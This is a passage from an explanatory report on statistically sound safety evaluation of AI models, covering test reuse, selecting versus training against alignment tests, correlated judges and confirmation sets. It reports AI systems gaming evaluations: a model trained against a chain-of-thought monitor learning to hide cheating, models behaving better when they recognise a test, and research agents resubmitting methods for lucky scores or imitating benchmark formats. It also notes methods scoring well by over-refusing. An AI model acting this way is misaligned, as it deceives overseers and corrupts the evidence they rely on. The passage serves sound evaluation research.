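The evaluator can do better by looking for skills it has missed and adding tasks that test them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They reduced the tasks to eight underlying skills, and the evaluator knew only four of them at first. When the evaluator never updated its tasks, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds. When it corrected 10% or 20% of the mix in each round, the loss rose for a while and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks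 operate this way.

The simulation assumes a developer that exploits everything it learns, so it is weak evidence of how much real developers specialise. It also assumes that the evaluator can find out what it has missed, for instance from users' reports of failures. Even so, the simulation shows a limit to replacing old prompts with similar ones. If the invented developer's 400 prompts are all in English, another 400 English prompts will correct for overfitting to particular wordings but won't reveal that the model is unsafe in Portuguese.

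### Rationing the suite

The hypothetical developer can't completely avoid adaptive reuse, because it needs to learn from its mistakes. But it can do most of that learning on development prompts and use the hidden suite sparingly.

Rationing depends on a log of every query. For each run, the log should record which candidate the team scored, who saw the result, how much they saw, and what they changed afterwards. It should include abandoned candidates and informal checks. Without those entries, nobody can tell whether a score of 3.5% belongs to the third candidate tested on these prompts or the three-hundredth.

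The amount of detail in each result matters as much as the number of runs. A pass-or-fail answer gives at most one bit of information, while a count of violations across 400 prompts has 401 possible values and gives at most 8.6 bits. A list of which prompts failed can give up to 400 bits, and reading the failed answers gives engineers ideas for fixing those specific prompts. The developer should normally return only a pass or fail, or a rate rounded to the nearest percentage point, which is about one standard error. Engineers will then miss some small but real improvements.

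Deciding in advance which scores will guide development also helps. In Allouah and Duchi's analysis, reusing a leaderboard that reports only one fixed weighted sum carries no more risk than reusing a test with one criterion, however many tests go into the sum. That advantage is lost if the team also receives the separate scores. Their theory covers weighted sums rather than safety limits, but the same caution applies to a table of thirty harm categories that engineers consult after every run. The developer can still measure all thirty and look at the separate scores when it has finished building candidates.

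The developer should retire prompts from the hidden suite once engineers have read the failures on them, or after a preset number of queries. Retired prompts remain useful for development. Their replacements should come from an unused reserve, along with new kinds of request that the old suite missed. The developer should score the incumbent on both the old and the new prompts, because the ImageNet replication showed how much difficulty can change even when people follow the same instructions. If the incumbent's violation rate is 3% on the old prompts and 6% on the new ones, the developer needs to find out whether the new prompts are harder or the old ones had become too familiar before applying the 4% limit to any other model.

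## Selecting with an alignment test compared with training on it

When a candidate model fails a safety test, the developer can discard it in favor of one that passes or train it until it passes. A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the developer trained the model to pass. This matters most for *alignment tests*, which look for signs that a model does not reliably do what its developers intend, such as lying or sabotage in staged situations. A model can show none of these signs and still be misaligned, so interpreting a pass requires knowing whether the developer trained the model on the test.

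### MacDermott's argument

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues for discarding. He was answering the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only pause development, which is implausible, or train against the detector, which is doomed. He starts from three premises:

- The developer has a list of training methods, and a method picked at random from it produces an aligned model 10% of the time.
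- Among models trained by these methods, 90% of the aligned ones pass the test and 90% of the misaligned ones fail it.
- The test is easy to get round. For any misaligned model that fails, a small change to the weights would give a misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developer trains one model after another, discards those that fail, and keeps the first that passes. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of them pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

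odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

Here the odds are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even. The developer needs to test between five and six models on average to find one that passes.

Suppose the developer instead changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. If the third premise holds, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is a small change that leaves a misaligned model misaligned. Once nearly all misaligned models pass, the ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the probability of alignment stays near 10%. The 50% follows from the premises by arithmetic, but this second result depends on a prediction about how training behaves, as MacDermott accepts.

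His analogy is a donor who wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If the donor stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably does speak French. If the donor first puts up a poster announcing the question, people will look up the answer.

In MacDermott's example, the developer takes the first model that scores above a fixed bar, and every misaligned model has the same 10% chance of passing. There is therefore no winner's curse, and a pass from the fiftieth model is as good evidence of alignment as a pass from the first. MacDermott acknowledges that the example is idealised, because real developers usually look for the best score and use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

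### How much the answer depends on the premises

The 50% depends heavily on the share of models that are aligned before the test. If only 1% are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/99 × 2, a probability of about 2%. MacDermott concedes this case. If none of twelve candidates is aligned and each misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of the twelve will still pass 72% of the time.

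A second test can help a great deal if it doesn't misclassify the same models as the first. In the original example, 180 models passed, and half of them were aligned. Suppose those 180 models take another test that is also right 90% of the time.

| How the tests' errors are related | Misaligned models that also pass the second test | Probability of alignment after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 90% |
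| Partly shared | 50% | 64% |
| Identical | 100% | 50% |

In the first two rows, 90% of the aligned models pass again. *Independent* here means that among aligned models, and separately among misaligned ones, passing one test makes a model no more likely to pass the other. If the tests have identical errors, the second adds nothing, however accurate it is on its own. Weak tests can also add up if their errors are independent. If 1% of models are aligned, a model that passes seven tests, each of which doubles the odds that it is aligned, has a 56% chance of being aligned, but a developer would struggle to find seven tests that independent.

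MacDermott's calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every method on the list works, and that otherwise it is hard and none does. One pass still raises the probability that the model is aligned to 50%. But if the first model fails and the next one passes, the two results cancel and the probability returns to 10%. If the attempts were independent, the earlier failure would not matter. The invented developer's twelve candidates come from two training runs, so for this purpose they are closer to two attempts than to twelve. If ten fail an alignment test, the developer has good reason to distrust the two that pass.

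### When training on the test gives a better model

A reply to MacDermott on the same forum accepts Bayes' rule and disputes what he puts into it. Training on a test changes how informative a pass is, but it can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. If the share of aligned models rises by enough, the developer can end up with a better model even though the test has become useless. These invented figures show how:

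| What the developer does | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only selects | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Trains on the test, and models only learn to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Trains on the test, and many models become aligned | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Trains on the test, and some models become aligned | 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% |

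The main dispute is over MacDermott's third premise, from which he infers that training will leave the share of aligned models unchanged. According to the reply, this does not follow, because the rest of the training objective also pushes the model in some direction. Timing also matters, because early in training a model may be too weak to fake a good result and its tendencies may still be forming, so pressure to pass could make it better behaved. Later, it may be able to fake the result easily. Cost is another concern in the reply, because a developer that can afford only one or two large training runs cannot keep discarding models until one passes.

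The reply is right that selection isn't always better. But the developer couldn't tell the two middle rows of the table apart, because every model passes in both, even though 10% are aligned in one and 60% in the other. Training on a test may improve the model, but the developer then needs some other evidence to find out whether it did.

Neither side offers experiments. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the wider debate, describes one by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that supports MacDermott's worry. They trained a model on coding tasks with a monitor that checked its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. The survey also cites results suggesting that training against several strong and varied monitors may be safe, and it quotes Neel Nanda's point that all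 training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour. If he is right, a developer can't avoid training on tests and has to decide which ones to hold back. The survey recommends holding some back, but warns that a reserved test is less useful if it fails in the same cases as the tests used in training.

### Reading the failures and retraining

Most development falls between selecting with the test and training on it. Staff read the failed answers, change the training data, retrain the model and test it again. The test is never part of the training objective, but its results still influence what the model is trained on.

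The 1,000 models show what this does to the value of a pass. At first 180 pass, half of them aligned, and 810 misaligned models fail. Instead of discarding the failures, the developer revises them. A revision can *repair* a misaligned model, so that it passes because it is now aligned, or *disguise* it, so that it passes but is still misaligned. If revision repairs a fraction r of the 810 and disguises a fraction d, the share of aligned models among all those that pass is

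(90 + 810r) / (180 + 810(r + d)).

This leaves out the ten aligned models that failed by mistake. If the developer discards every failure, r and d are both zero and the share is 50%. If revision disguises every failure, the share is 9%, close to MacDermott's prediction for training on the test. If revision repairs 30% and disguises 10%, the share rises to 66%, and if those figures are reversed it falls to 34%. In this example, revising the failures therefore beats discarding them whenever revision repairs more models than it disguises. The developer can't use the test to distinguish repaired models from disguised ones, because both pass.

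How engineers revise a candidate gives some indication of whether they are training on the test or selecting with it. Suppose that nine of a candidate's 14 violations are responses to requests framed as fiction. If engineers add those nine prompts to the training data with refusals attached, they are training on the test, even though a person copied the prompts. The candidate will probably refuse those prompts and close variants, but may still comply with other fictional requests. If the engineers trace the fault to a batch of stories that contained working instructions and remove the batch, they are changing a cause that also affects requests outside the test. If they drop that training run and take a candidate from the other one, they are selecting.

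Most of the original screening remains after one round of revision, but after twenty, nearly every surviving candidate passes because it was revised. The share of aligned models is then close to r/(r + d), regardless of the test's initial accuracy. A developer that tests successive snapshots and adjusts the data between them can easily reach twenty rounds without ever deciding to train on the test.

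To find out whether a revision was a repair, the developer needs evidence from cases the revision did not target. In the fiction example, it could ask writers who haven't seen the failures to write new fictional requests. If the violation rate falls on the old prompts but not on the new ones, the revision only taught the candidate to recognise the old ones. If it falls on both, the revision may be a repair, though that conclusion is only as reliable as the scoring on both sets.

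### Errors that new prompts do not remove

Besides chance error, a candidate's score can contain *systematic* error, which would recur on any similar set of prompts. For example, a judge model may fail to flag harmful instructions that come with a disclaimer, so a candidate that adds disclaimers consistently looks safer than it is.

Selection favours both kinds of error. Suppose the twelve candidates' true violation rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the chance error is again 1.09 points. Suppose also that the judge misjudges each candidate's rate by an amount that depends on its style, with a standard deviation of 1 point and an average of zero. If all three are normal and independent, the candidate with the lowest score looks like this on average:

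| Figure | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Score that won the comparison | 2.1% |
| Score on new prompts, same judge | 3.2% |
| True rate | 4.1% |

New prompts remove the effect of luck and raise the measured rate from 2.1% to 3.2%. The true rate is 4.1%, and the remaining 0.9 points come from the judge's error. Ten thousand more prompts would make the 3.2% estimate more precise but would not correct that error, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the model is within the 4% limit.

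Training against the judge would make this worse, because it can move a model towards blind spots that none of the twelve candidates exploit, whereas selection can only favour the ones they already do. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test also creates a systematic error, and new prompts won't remove it if they still look like a test. To reduce systematic error, the developer has to change how it tests, for instance by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

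### Several judges with the same faults

Another common remedy is to use several judge models and average their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can help less than the number of judges suggests. If J judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

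J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation, four judges are worth four. Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of four reward models (models trained to score answers) from three model families, and found that it was worth only about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Averaging then reduces the typical error by 18%, compared with 50% for four independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1.8.

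Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar with nine judges on a classification task with known answers. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. A developer that counted only how often the judges were all right or all wrong together would have counted 341 items, including the 51 (15%) that all nine got wrong.

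Agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are right. Averaging their scores removes the errors that make them disagree but leaves the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can measure these shared errors. If all the judges give an answer an extra point, the scores are the same whether the answer deserved the point or every judge made the same mistake. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that can check the answer exactly.

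Searching through more options gives shared errors more chances to decide the result. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions about how errors are distributed, picking the best of K answers to a prompt overstates its quality on average by at most

√(2v · ln K),

where v is the variance of the panel's average error, leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Going from 12 options to 1,200 raises this limit by about 70%. More judges lower v, but not below the variance of the error they share. The result concerns single answers, and it would carry over to whole candidates only if their scoring errors behaved in the same way.

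Their own experiments show some benefit from a panel. On 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, using five judges instead of one to choose answers raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than a plain average at choosing answers. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models, and they don't directly measure safety.

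The outside evidence also has to be reliable. The figure of 1.5 comes from comparing the four judges with another judge model, and any mistake by that model looks like a mistake that all four share, so the true figure could be higher. Two reference judges agreed moderately on mathematics (a correlation of 0.42), but on open-ended prompts their correlation was −0.21. Whether an answer is harmful is usually more like an open-ended question than a mathematical one. For the invented developer, human labels on a few hundred answers would probably be more useful than a fifth judge model.

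### An experiment that kept its tests apart

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give the most detailed evidence on which safety improvements last when safety tests guide the search for them. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and received its scores. They never saw the test items, but they did see the score on each test before trying again, so the process went well beyond simply selecting a model.

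Chen and colleagues gave different tests different jobs:

| Test | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks per behaviour | Guide the agents | Scores improved for all ten behaviours |
| One benchmark the agents did not know about | Choose among the leading methods | The agents' top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten |
| Petri, an automated audit | Judge the chosen method | Safer than the original model in almost every comparison |

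In Petri, a language model invents a scenario, converses with the model under test, and scores its worst behaviour. In the main experiment, Petri's results did not influence which method was chosen, so they are the cleanest evidence of the three. The result on the hidden benchmark is also fair, because it concerns the method that ranked first before anyone used that benchmark to choose. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

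This is encouraging because it shows that many rounds of development against safety tests can produce improvements that hold up elsewhere. But Chen and colleagues picked each hidden benchmark to test the same cause of bad behaviour in a new setting, so a method that stops a model lying under pressure might still do nothing about a model that lies because it was told to. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing scores. The agents' best method did better, but they acknowledge that its score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150.

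Guiding the work with varied benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. On two related benchmarks the team had not used, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%. Three larger teams each worked on jailbreaks with a single benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on average none of their winning methods made a noticeable difference on the others. Some methods scored well simply by refusing more, and the highest scores on two of the benchmarks tended to come from methods that a separate check rejected for over-refusal.

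Even with several benchmarks, the final gains in benchmark score may have achieved little. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from different places in the ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
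| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the lower half. On deception, the winner did no better than a middling method. This could be because the agents had begun to exploit features of the benchmarks that the audit doesn't share, or because the small models were close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per behaviour are too few to tell which.

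The experiment provides weaker evidence about lost capability. A method failed the capability check only if the whole margin of error around its score lay below the original model's score, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, which is large enough to matter to a developer weighing safety against capability.

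Some agents also tried to cheat, and a monitor found 39 cases in 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, which deliberately exploits the winner's curse. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 cases, a resubmission, reached the top three in its ranking. The monitor may have missed subtler cases, and a more determined agent would be harder to catch.

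In a further experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri to guide the work. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was no longer an independent test, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment.

Even in the main experiment, the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the model that ran the Petri audits were all versions of Claude, so they could have had the same blind spots. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research of this kind could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is aligned. They are mainly concerned with work that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose problems with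 established benchmarks, and they accept that their results may not extend to problems without them.

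## Checking the chosen candidate on fresh data

The Petri audit was the most convincing evidence in Chen and colleagues' experiment because it had no influence on which method won. A developer can get similar evidence about a release by holding back some test items until it has chosen a candidate. This only works if the developer does the steps in the right order and holds back enough items.

### The procedure in order

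1. Before scoring any candidate, divide the items into a selection set and a confirmation set, and write down the scoring rules and the pass mark.
2. Score all the candidates on the selection set and choose one by the rule written in advance.
3. Freeze the complete candidate, including its weights, system prompt, safeguards and settings.
4. Run the frozen candidate once on the confirmation set.
5. Release it if it passes. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

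The rate measured in step 4 is unbiased however many candidates the developer chose from, because the developer did not use the confirmation items to build or select the chosen one.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study software gates that let an AI system act only when its prediction looks reliable enough. Before drawing the final sample, they fix how the gate scores cases, how it groups them for reporting, the order in which it will try settings, and the population the cases come from. The hypothetical developer would likewise settle the judge model and its instructions, any harm categories with their own limits, any fallback settings, and the mix of requests in advance.

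The confirmation set should also include harmless prompts and capability tests, since the chosen candidate's capability score is probably inflated too. Requiring the candidate to pass every check doesn't raise the risk of a false pass on any one of them, but it makes a good candidate more likely to fail.

### How many fresh items a limit needs

Suppose the limit is a 1% violation rate and the candidate has no violations. A candidate with a true rate of exactly 1% has probability 0.99ⁿ of completing n independent items without a violation. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 items without a violation show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that a candidate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this candidate is 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how many safe candidates there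 were to begin with.

If the developer allows some violations, the pass mark is the largest number x for which

Σ C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing over i from 0 to x,

where L is the limit and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For a 4% limit and 400 fresh items, x is 9. A candidate at exactly 4% has a 4.0% chance of 9 or fewer violations and a 7.3% chance of 10 or fewer.

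The chosen candidate must violate the rules in 2.25% or less of the fresh tests, which is 9 violations or fewer, to show that its true rate is below 4%. A candidate with a true rate of 5% stays within the selection limit of 16 violations about one time in five, but it has 9 or fewer only about one time in 240.

Many good candidates also fail a strict pass mark. A candidate's chance of passing is given by the same sum, with its true rate in place of L. Priye and colleagues call this chance the availability of the certificate. The table shows it for a 4% limit.

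| Fresh items | Most violations allowed | Chance of passing, true rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 86% | 43% | 15% |
| 400 | 9 | 99% | 72% | 24% |
| 800 | 22 | over 99% | 94% | 39% |
| 1,600 | 50 | over 99% | over 99% | 65% |

The number of items needed depends mostly on how far the candidate's true rate is below the limit. In the earlier example with known true rates, candidate C was the most capable one within the 4% limit, with a rate of 3.9%. It would pass a 400-item check only about 5% of the time, and the developer would need roughly 235,000 items to give it an 80% chance. Candidate B, at 3%, would need about 2,200 items, and candidate A, at 2%, about 500. Priye and colleagues give a similar example for a gate that may be wrong at most 10% of the time and is certified separately for each of 50 groups of cases. An 80% chance of certifying a group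 takes 450 cases from that group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

A developer with 400 confirmation items should therefore choose a candidate well inside the limit. The most capable candidate that barely met the limit on the selection set will usually fail the confirmation.

Keeping the incumbent after every failed confirmation can leave users with the less safe model, for example if the incumbent has a violation rate of 6% and the new candidate 3.5%. A developer that foresees this can also score the incumbent on the confirmation set, and state beforehand that a clear improvement in a paired comparison is enough for release. The developer would then be claiming only that the new model is safer than the old one, not that it meets the limit.

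### When the candidate fails

Suppose the chosen candidate has 13 violations on the confirmation set and fails. The developer could easily run the same 400 items on the runner-up, but even a result of 8 violations wouldn't confirm it. The developer would have used the items to choose between two candidates, which makes them a selection set. If the runner-up had failed too, the developer would presumably have tried a third candidate.

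If all twelve candidates had true rates just above 4% and their test results were independent, testing them one after another would produce a false pass about 39% of the time, compared with 4% for a single candidate. Reading the 13 failures and fixing them before the next attempt would be adaptive reuse, which is even worse. Rerunning the same candidate in the hope of better answers also counts as another attempt.

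Testing the runner-up on fresh items makes its score unbiased, but each further attempt is another chance for a candidate to pass by luck. The developer can allow for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With two attempts at 2.5% each, on separate sets of 400 items, the pass mark falls from 9 violations to 8. A candidate with a true violation rate of 2% then has a 59% chance of passing its attempt, instead of 72%.

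If the developer has no second set, it should keep the incumbent, move the opened items to its development prompts, and write new test items before trying again. Alternatively, it can plan from the start to test several candidates on one set, with a stricter pass mark for each.

### Scarce and related items

Holding items back is harder when each one takes a lot of time to run and review. Suppose a developer has time for only 40 long agent tasks, each of which takes hours of computing and a person to read the record. If it uses 20 to choose a model and 20 to confirm the choice, seeing no failures in the second 20 shows only that the failure rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. If it chooses with quicker automated tests and saves all 40 tasks for confirmation, seeing no failures lowers that bound to about 7%.

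When test items are scarce, most should go to confirming the choice, because confirmation is the last step that can catch a bad one. In experiments on classifying customers' requests, Priye and colleagues used 10% of the data to build options, 10% to choose among them and 60% to certify the choice. They used the remaining 20% to simulate real use.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, is difficult to divide in this way. Experts adapt their attacks to a model's answers, so two candidates never face quite the same test, and a week of attacking one candidate makes an expert better at attacking the next. A developer with six experts could use two to help choose a candidate and have the other four attack only the frozen candidate. The experts' attacks aren't a random sample from a population of requests, so the pass marks above don't apply. A rule such as "no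 successful attack of this severity in 200 hours of work" makes more sense.

Related items provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and the formula for correlated judges applies to them too. If the 400 confirmation prompts were 100 requests in four wordings each, and the results for any two wordings of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the prompts would provide as much information as 160 independent ones. The pass mark would then fall to about 2 violations in 160, or 5 in the original 400. If a candidate's results were always the same for all four wordings of a request, it could pass only with no violations.

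The developer must also keep each group of related prompts in the same set. Suppose the suite has 200 requests in four wordings each, or 800 prompts. If the developer shuffled the prompts and split them in half, about seven in eight requests would appear in both sets. A candidate chosen partly for refusing one wording would then be tested on another wording of the same request in the confirmation. Harmless counterparts should go in the same set as the harmful requests they resemble.

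### What reusing the data costs

A developer short of evaluation items may be tempted to choose among candidates on the same data it used to build them. Priye and colleagues measured the effect of this in simulations. Their gates handle many categories of request, which a developer can combine into groups before certifying each group. A good grouping lets the gate certify a large share of the traffic.

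One simulation ran 20 plans in each of 64 conditions. Each plan built eight groupings from half of the planning data, then used either the same half or the other half to estimate how much traffic each grouping would certify. The grouping with the highest estimate was chosen, and its estimate was compared with the true value.

| Data used to choose | Average overestimate | Average shortfall from the best of the eight |
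|---|---|---|
| The half that built the groupings | 0.343 | 0.072 |
| The other half | 0.047 | 0.034 |

These figures are shares of all traffic, so choosing with the same data used to build the options overstated the result by 34 percentage points. Priye and colleagues warn that selection bias explains only part of the difference. Their estimates rely on a simplified calculation and uncertain error rates, and the two procedures can pick different groupings. They also ran this audit afterwards, on saved results.

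Choosing the groupings on separate data also improved results on simulated certification data, where the gates certified 4.8 points more traffic on average and did better in 53 of the 64 conditions. Choosing on all the planning data, or rotating the roles among five parts of it, produced no gain at the median and a slight loss on average.

The remaining overestimate of 4.7 points shows why a selection set can't also serve as the confirmation set. Priye and colleagues therefore certify the chosen grouping on a third sample. The invented developer would similarly have development prompts, a selection set and a confirmation set.

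### Letting items take turns

The SIREN method uses every item for both selection and evaluation, but never for both at once. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, designed it for automatic tuners, which are programs that search for prompts to improve a language model's performance. It starts after the tuner has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts, and it needs a pool of items that the tuner did not use.

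SIREN randomly divides this pool into a scoring part and a held-out part. It gives prompt k the weight

e^(s_k/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ),

where s_k is the prompt's score on the scoring part, the sum covers the whole shortlist, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. It then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out part. The main experiments repeat this for ten random divisions, each with half the items in the scoring part, and average the results.

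To find the margin of error, SIREN uses a *bootstrap* over items, which estimates how much the result would vary if different items were drawn. An item affects the result directly when it is in the held-out part, and indirectly, through the weights, when it is in the scoring part. SIREN adds up both effects for each item, multiplies each total by a random number, and sums the products. The spread of 2,000 such sums gives a confidence interval without rerunning the tuner.

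Ordinary confidence intervals don't correct for selection. In a simulation with 50 equally good options and 500 items, a standard 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true score only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed it was too high. Intervals around SIREN's estimate contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tried SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They used eleven open models, two tuners and four limits on the tuner's use of text, which made 176 combinations across the two subjects. The tuners worked with 100 questions per subject, and the tuned models were evaluated on separate pools of 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. The table compares SIREN with simpler ways of reporting a tuned model's score. Gaps and errors are in percentage points, and the last column counts how often each method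 correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

| Way of reporting | Average gap from a common reference | Average error against its own target | Right about tuning, own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| One division, winner scored on the held-out part | 1.67 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| Ten divisions, each winner scored on the held-out part | 1.30 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
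| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

SIREN looks far better than the alternatives in the first column of results, where every method is compared with the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule. With τ = 1, the setting used here, that rule gives all prompts nearly equal weight. If one of ten prompts scores five points higher than the rest, its weight is 10.5% instead of 10%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best prompt would score higher than that even without luck.

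The next column compares each method's estimate with the result its own selection rule would give on redrawn items. By that measure, reporting the best score is as accurate as SIREN. But the comparison treats each prompt's score on the full pool as its true score, so it can't measure how much the pool as a whole happened to favour the winner. The simulations are better evidence that SIREN removes the winner's curse. With 50 identical options, the best score was too high by 4.0 points on average, while SIREN's estimate was off by 0.3.

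Splitting the pool once into two parts, as the simple procedure does, gave the largest error against its own target, probably because it scores the winner on only part of the pool, and a smaller sample gives a noisier score. The pass mark of 9 in 400 is so strict because it allows for that noise.

SIREN can't replace a confirmation set in the invented case. It estimates the average result of a rule that picks a prompt at random according to the weights, but the developer will release one particular candidate. It also treats the shortlist as fixed, so its guarantee doesn't cover variation between searches. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole search for one model on law questions, SIREN's rule applied to the original shortlist scored 0.47 points lower than the prompts the repeated searches returned. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.98 to +1.89, too wide to show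 whether the two scores were within a point of each other.

The theory also requires a *smooth selector*, meaning that a small change in scores causes only a small change in the weights. Picking the top scorer isn't smooth, because one answer can change which candidate wins. In simulations with two nearly equal options, 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights. A 4% safety limit isn't smooth either, because the seventeenth violation makes a candidate ineligible. SIREN is more useful for judging a team's usual method of tuning prompts than for approving a release.

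### Changes after the check

A confirmation result applies only to the exact version tested. Engineers may later compress the model by storing its weights less precisely, to make it faster and cheaper to run. Someone may rewrite the system prompt or loosen a filter that annoys users. Each change produces a new candidate, even if the name and most of the weights stay the same.

A small change to the model can alter its answers to borderline requests while barely changing its average capability score. The easiest solution is to make all planned changes first, then check the version that users will receive. Compression can usually be planned, so there is little reason to leave it until after the check.

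If the model is modified later, rerunning the original 400 items is useful but not sufficient. The earlier version may have passed partly because those items happened to suit it, and most of them probably suit the modified version too. Suppose the number of violations rises from 8 to 12, with six new ones and two that disappeared. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.29, so chance could easily explain the difference. But the approximate 95% upper limit on the increase is 2.2 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with a much less safe model.

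A modified version of the model needs to be tested on fresh items against the original pass mark. An added filter that can only block answers is an exception because it can't create violations, though the developer would still have to check for over-refusal. It helps to agree before release which changes require a full check, since the people who want a change will tend to consider it minor.

### What fresh items cannot repair

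Fresh items don't correct errors that recur on every set, such as when judge models all miss the same flaws. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, describe a similar problem in research on policies such as matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a different city, so researchers train a model to predict this and use such predictions both to choose placements and to estimate the benefit.

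Bastani and colleagues simulated a setting in which no placement policy could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation methods still produced estimates of employment gains of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range of published estimates. Training one model to choose placements and another, on separate data, to evaluate them does not reliably solve this problem, because both models can make the same systematic errors. The policy then favours placements that both models overrate.

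They accept that dividing the data works when a developer compares a few options that apply to everyone and can measure each option's average result without bias. A release decision meets that condition if people label the answers accurately or a program can check them exactly. If a judge model labels them, the decision is more like the refugee example.

Fresh items also represent only the population they came from. Priye and colleagues tested gates for a request-routing system, which they had certified to be right at least 90% of the time when the system acted. When requests outside the system's scope rose from about 6% in the original data to 30% of traffic, the gates were right only 75% of the time. In another test, they made 2.5% of the previously reliable answers wrong without changing the requests. A monitor detected this within 2,000 checks only 11% of the time. The invented developer's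 400 prompts could become outdated in the same way if users discover a new jailbreak the week after release.

A sample of this size is too small to rule out very rare harms. Showing that a candidate does something catastrophic in fewer than one request in 10,000 would take about 30,000 relevant items with no failures. For such harms, the developer has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the model has the necessary knowledge or whether another safeguard would stop the answer from reaching the user.

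## Judging every candidate on the same data with a valid guarantee

A developer with too few test items to hold any back for confirmation can still score every candidate on all of them, choose one by its scores, and keep the risk of releasing an unacceptable model at 5%. This requires a stricter pass mark, because the guarantee must hold for all twelve candidates at once.

### Why the developer may choose freely among those that pass

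Suppose the pass mark is strict enough that, with probability at least 95%, no candidate above the 4% limit passes. The family-wise error rate is then at most 5%. When no candidate above the limit passes, every passing candidate is acceptable, so the developer can choose among them in any way, including by using the same scores to pick the most capable.

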